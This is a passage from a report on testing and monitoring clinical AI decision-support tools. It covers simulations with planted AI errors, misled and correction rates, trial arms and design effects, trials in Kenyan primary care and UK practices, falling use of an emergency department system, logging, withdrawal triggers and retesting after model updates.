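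There is no standard method for any of this. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that researchers vary widely in how they describe and report silent trials, and that there is no formal guidance. A vendor's claim that its product has passed a silent trial therefore means little without the number of patients, how they were chosen and what counted as a right answer.

### A simulation with known errors

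The second stage measures how clinicians respond to the AI's advice. The cases should come from the silent run and include the AI's own mistakes, since invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. For each case, some clinicians see correct advice, some see incorrect advice and some see none. Comparing their answers to the same case separates the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case.

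A hospital's own simulation should open with a run of good advice, like the study by Dratsch and colleagues described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the share for very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%.

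The hospital should put the correction and misled rates from the simulation, and the numbers of cases from the silent run, into the gain formula to get a prediction it can test on real patients. The average score is not very informative here, as in the earlier experiments with planted errors.

The simulated errors should include cases where the AI wrongly finds nothing. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, call it "AI omission trust" when clinicians treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. They point out that if a doctor misses a nodule on a film the tool left unmarked, the hospital will record her mistake with no trace of the AI's part in it. This is a hypothesis, and they have no data on how often it happens. They also argue that making clinicians answer first can't prevent it, since there is no advice to hold back. That is true if the software asks for an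 answer only when it has a finding to show. If it asks on every film, the doctor has to answer before she knows whether the tool found anything.

Written cases can't test everything. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested how clinicians responded when an AI gave them some unsafe recommendations while they treated simulated sepsis patients in a realistic mock-up. It examined whether they would reject these recommendations or ask a senior colleague for help, and whether another person could talk them out of their first decision. A hospital that relies on senior staff to catch the AI's errors also needs to test whether that safeguard works.

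### Why ordinary trials miss overreliance

Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 (2%) of the 1,000 cases in a trial. Clinicians would have got all 20 right alone, but the advice misled them in 10. The misled rate is 50%, but its 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 73%.

Average accuracy can hide overreliance on AI advice. If the advice misled clinicians into 10 errors in 1,000 cases, accuracy would fall by one percentage point. But if it also corrected 30 errors in other cases, the trial would show a net gain of two points, and the hospital might conclude that overreliance was not a concern.

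Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would take about 96 AI errors, or 4,800 cases. Comparing two policies would take more cases in total, because researchers would need about 93 AI errors, or 4,650 cases, under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the misled rate from 50% to 30%. A simulation can produce 93 errors by giving 31 clinicians three wrong suggestions each, although it should include somewhat more errors because answers from the same clinician tend to be alike.

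Researchers should therefore use the simulation to measure the misled rate closely. A trial in the clinic can establish other things, such as whether clinicians use the advice when they are busy and whether patients do better.

### Arms, outcomes and carry-over

A trial of display policies could have four arms:

| Arm | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | No advice, while the AI runs silently |
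| Concurrent | The advice and the case together |
| Clinician-first | The advice after she has recorded an answer |
| Contradiction only | The advice only if it differs from her recorded answer |

A trial doesn't need a separate group of patients to test the AI alone, because the software stores an answer for every patient in every arm. Researchers can score those answers without basing anyone's treatment solely on them.

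Running the AI silently in the first arm has another advantage. In a concurrent arm, nobody records an unaided answer, so researchers can't see who changed her mind. But they know which cases the AI got wrong in both arms, and they can compare clinicians' accuracy on those cases with and without the advice:

misled rate = 1 − (share right with advice ÷ share right without advice), in cases the AI gets wrong

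correction rate = (share right with advice − share right without advice) ÷ share wrong without advice, in cases the AI gets right

If, in cases the AI gets wrong, clinicians are right 60% of the time without advice and 30% of the time with it, the misled rate is 50%. Like the gain formula, this calculation assumes that wrong advice never helps and right advice never harms.

The researchers should also record the time spent on each case, how often clinicians opened the advice, the harm from each kind of error, and what happened to the patients. They need to choose the main outcome in advance, because with this many measures, one will probably show a benefit from the AI by chance.

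Carry-over occurs when a clinician's experience in one arm affects her work in another. After using the AI on some days, she may find less on days without it, as the Polish endoscopists did, which would exaggerate the benefit of the advice. Or she may learn from the AI to check behind the collarbone and keep doing so without it, which would make the benefit look too small.

The simplest safeguard is to keep each clinician in one arm throughout. She can still pick up habits from colleagues in other arms, and randomizing whole clinics would prevent that. But patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, so each additional patient there adds less information. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which the sample has to grow:

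design effect = 1 + (patients per group − 1) × similarity within groups

Similarity is 0 if patients' outcomes are no more alike within a group than across groups, and 1 if all patients in a group have the same outcome. The Kenyan trial described below randomized clinicians. Its planners assumed about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a similarity of about 0.006. If they had randomized the 16 clinics instead, with about 560 patients each, the same similarity would have given a design effect of about 4. Their target of 9,000 patients would then have provided as much information as about 2,200 individually randomized patients, rather than 6,000.

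A third option is to randomize days. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes a trial that randomly assigned weekdays to routine care or to AI triage, which moved suspicious chest X-rays up for immediate reporting. This design suits a tool that mainly reorders a queue, but it works poorly for one that may change how clinicians search an image, because their new habits would carry over to routine-care days.

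Whatever the trial's design, the software should use each clinician's login to keep her in her assigned arm, and should record what she actually saw. The hospital should also measure everyone's unaided performance before the trial begins, and analyse the first few weeks separately because people will still be learning the display.

### Better notes in Kenyan primary care

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the language model GPT-4o with 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Between April and July 2025, 52 of the officers in the study had access to the model through the patient record and 51 did not. The model processed the officer's notes and returned suggestions with a green, yellow or red signal. This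 is close to a critique, because the advice responded to what the officer had written.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care or having a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients with AI and 2.0% of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

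The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, perhaps because the mix of clinics differed between the arms. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI arm and 9% of those in the other. The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The planners had sized the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

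Family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 consultations. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. The physicians were judging what the officer wrote, and no test confirmed the diagnosis. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. Some decisions probably did change, though. In an unplanned analysis, spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower with AI, while running the model cost $0.04.

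The physicians then reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged 71.6% of these responses unjustified. As most of the alerts were good, this suggests that officers often relied on the advice too little.

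The audit reveals much less about overreliance. There were only 42 bad alerts, and nobody knows what the officers would have done without them. The review also left out the green signals, where any problem the model missed would be. Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for randomized trials of AI. Similar standards exist for trial protocols (SPIRIT-AI) and for early tests with clinicians (DECIDE-AI). These standards make a study easier to judge, but researchers can follow them fully without measuring a misled rate.

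The trial also shows the value of logging what clinicians see. A configuration error briefly gave some officers in the control arm access to the AI, affecting 45 consultations before staff fixed it.

### Tools that doctors stopped using

Kenyan officers got the advice without asking for it, but the next two tools required more effort. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomized 205 UK primary care practices to routine care or to training with a stethoscope that checks for heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses was 6% lower in the stethoscope practices (interval 14% lower to 2% higher), so the trial did not show the hoped-for increase.

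Doctors had used the stethoscope for 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, so at most 1.8% of patients were examined with it. If the examined patients had average risk and the device doubled their chance of a diagnosis, diagnoses across the practices would rise by less than 2%, which the trial could not have detected. The actual effect could have been larger, because doctors listen to the hearts of patients they are worried about.

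The same selection makes the more favourable result hard to interpret. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses among patients examined with the device as among those who weren't. But patients who are short of breath are more likely to be examined with it and also more likely to have heart failure. Randomization protects only the comparison between whole practices.

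Some practices came to use the device less. Kelshiker told Medcalf that it added steps to routine care and worked poorly with record systems. A hospital could find problems like these by testing a device at one clinic for a few weeks before paying for a large trial.

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study of Shaked, a system that combines several language models, in the emergency department at Rambam, a hospital in Haifa. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the system and one without. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate. But use dropped from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds that a doctor would open the system fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opens it for 60% of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after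 four hours and about 10% after eight.

Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports the developers' claim that the system cut the time to admit patients by an hour and waits for specialists by 25 minutes. The developers may be measuring something different over a longer period, but the study found no such reduction in length of stay. The summary doesn't describe any randomization, so the two units may also have differed in other ways.

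Falling use reduces the benefit of the advice. If doctors would make 50 more correct decisions per 1,000 cases by always seeing the advice, they would make only 15 more by opening it in a random 30% of cases. But doctors don't choose cases at random. At Rambam, the odds of using the system were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so doctors may have kept it for cases where they expected it to help. A hospital can check this by comparing the stored advice in opened and unopened cases. If the unopened advice would have corrected many errors, the hospital should try showing advice automatically late in a shift, when tired doctors are least likely to ask for it.

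### How seldom studies measure patient outcomes

These studies are unusual because they followed what happened in working clinics. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies published from 2015 to October 2025, about 86% of which reported positive results. Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions judged effectiveness by patients' clinical outcomes, although an effect on patients should be easiest to look for in such studies. Only 11 of the 140 were designed to study how a tool fits into an organization. Of the 57 that measured trust, six checked whether clinicians trusted the AI when trust was warranted.

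Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. A breast screening trial reached that size, but a single hospital can't do so for every tool. It can instead measure an outcome that the decision affects more directly and that still matters to patients, such as fractures that staff missed at the first visit, and pool its results with other hospitals using the same policy. It should not treat better notes as proof that patients are healthier.

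### Who watches, and what they record

The tool, the patients and the staff keep changing after a trial ends. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner for each tool, alongside a group with expertise in areas such as data science, safety and law. The vendor can supply technical information, but the hospital should keep its own record of which version is running. The clinical owner needs the authority to switch off the advice without waiting for the group to meet.

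In Europe, this work will overlap with the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires after a product goes on sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends using the purchase contract to divide the duties between the supplier and the hospital. The hospital should keep the job of tracking how its clinicians respond to the advice.

For each case, the log should contain:

- the model version, the data it received and any data that were missing
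- the AI's answer, including answers that the display policy hid
- what the clinician saw and when she saw it
- her unaided answer, if she recorded one, and her final decision
- her reason for rejecting the advice
- the confirmed diagnosis and any harm, added later

*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* proposes a similar record for software that grades prostate biopsies, including whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI's result. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* adds that hospitals should break down the rate of rejected advice by clinicians' specialty and seniority. If specialists reject most alerts and junior doctors accept most, the overall rate will look unremarkable even though both groups may need attention.

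Logs show what staff do but seldom why. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) studied an earlier version of the Kenyan tool by combining usage data from eight months of consultations with information from 42 staff members. A few interviews each quarter would be enough to find out that a tool takes too many clicks.

### What triggers withdrawal

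Confirmed diagnoses can take months, so the hospital also needs a faster warning. It could count how often the AI disagrees with clinicians' unaided answers. In the first 1,000-case example, they disagreed in 22% of cases, so a batch of 200 new cases should produce about 44 disagreements. Only about one batch in 500 would produce 62 or more by chance. If a fault raised the disagreement rate to 35%, about nine batches in ten would reach 62.

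The count has to use answers clinicians recorded before they saw the advice. When a tool fails and clinicians follow it, their final decisions still agree with it, and the log looks normal. Few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed that their AI was failing, so the hospital can't rely on complaints either. Under a concurrent policy, the unaided answers can come from the random sample of cases where clinicians still answer first. If that sample is a tenth of all cases, a department with 200 cases a week would complete a batch in ten weeks. It could use smaller batches if it accepted more false alarms.

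The hospital should write down its triggers before the tool goes live, when nobody is yet defending a decision to keep it. These could be a starting point:

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The model version changes without notice | Hides the advice until staff have retested it |
| Wrong advice probably contributed to a death or severe injury | Hides the advice for similar cases that day, then investigates |
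| Disagreements with unaided answers pass the limit | Hides the advice while staff check the data and a sample of cases |
| The advice causes more harm than it prevents in one group of patients | Withholds it for that group |
| Alerts increase but clinicians act on no more of them | Changes the threshold or the display |
| Clinicians stop opening the advice | Finds out why, and removes the tool if it can't fix the cause |

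A department that hides the advice can keep the AI running in the background, so that staff can see when its performance has recovered. Hiding the advice can put patients at risk, because clinicians who have worked with the tool for a year may have come to depend on it. For the first few weeks, the department may need a second reader for the kinds of case in which the advice used to correct the most errors.

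*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for rules on retiring models, but limited evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt or retire them in practice.

### Why each update needs a new test

An update can make the AI more accurate but make the joint system worse. Suppose the first AI, which gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, makes most of its errors in patients over 85. Clinicians have learned this, so its wrong advice misleads them in only 20% of the cases where it could. The new version gets 920 right, but its errors are spread across all ages, so its wrong advice again misleads clinicians in 50% of the cases where it could.

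| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 900 | 920 |
| Only the AI right | 160 | 168 |
| Only the clinician right | 60 | 48 |
| Correction rate | 50% | 50% |
| Misled rate | 20% | 50% |
| Gain from showing the advice | +68 | +60 |

The update fixes 20 of the AI's errors, but the team gets eight fewer cases right. Clinicians may eventually learn the new version's weaknesses, but until then the team's additional errors affect patients. Any on-screen warning about patients over 85 is also out of date.

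Testing an update doesn't always require a new trial. The hospital can keep a few thousand past cases with confirmed diagnoses and run the old and new versions on them, which might take a day. If the answers barely change, the owner can approve the update and watch the logs more closely for a month. If they change in many cases, or in any dangerous ones, clinicians should work through those cases in a short simulation. A new kind of output, such as a written explanation instead of a label, requires another randomized comparison because it may change both rates.

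*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals formally approve each update and keep the ability to restore the previous version. When a language model runs on the vendor's computers, a hospital can do this only if its contract guarantees notice of changes and continued access to the old version. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for a particular time because newer models will probably perform differently. Their trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and appeared in June 2026, so a clinic that installs a newer model after reading it is adopting an update that the trial did not test.
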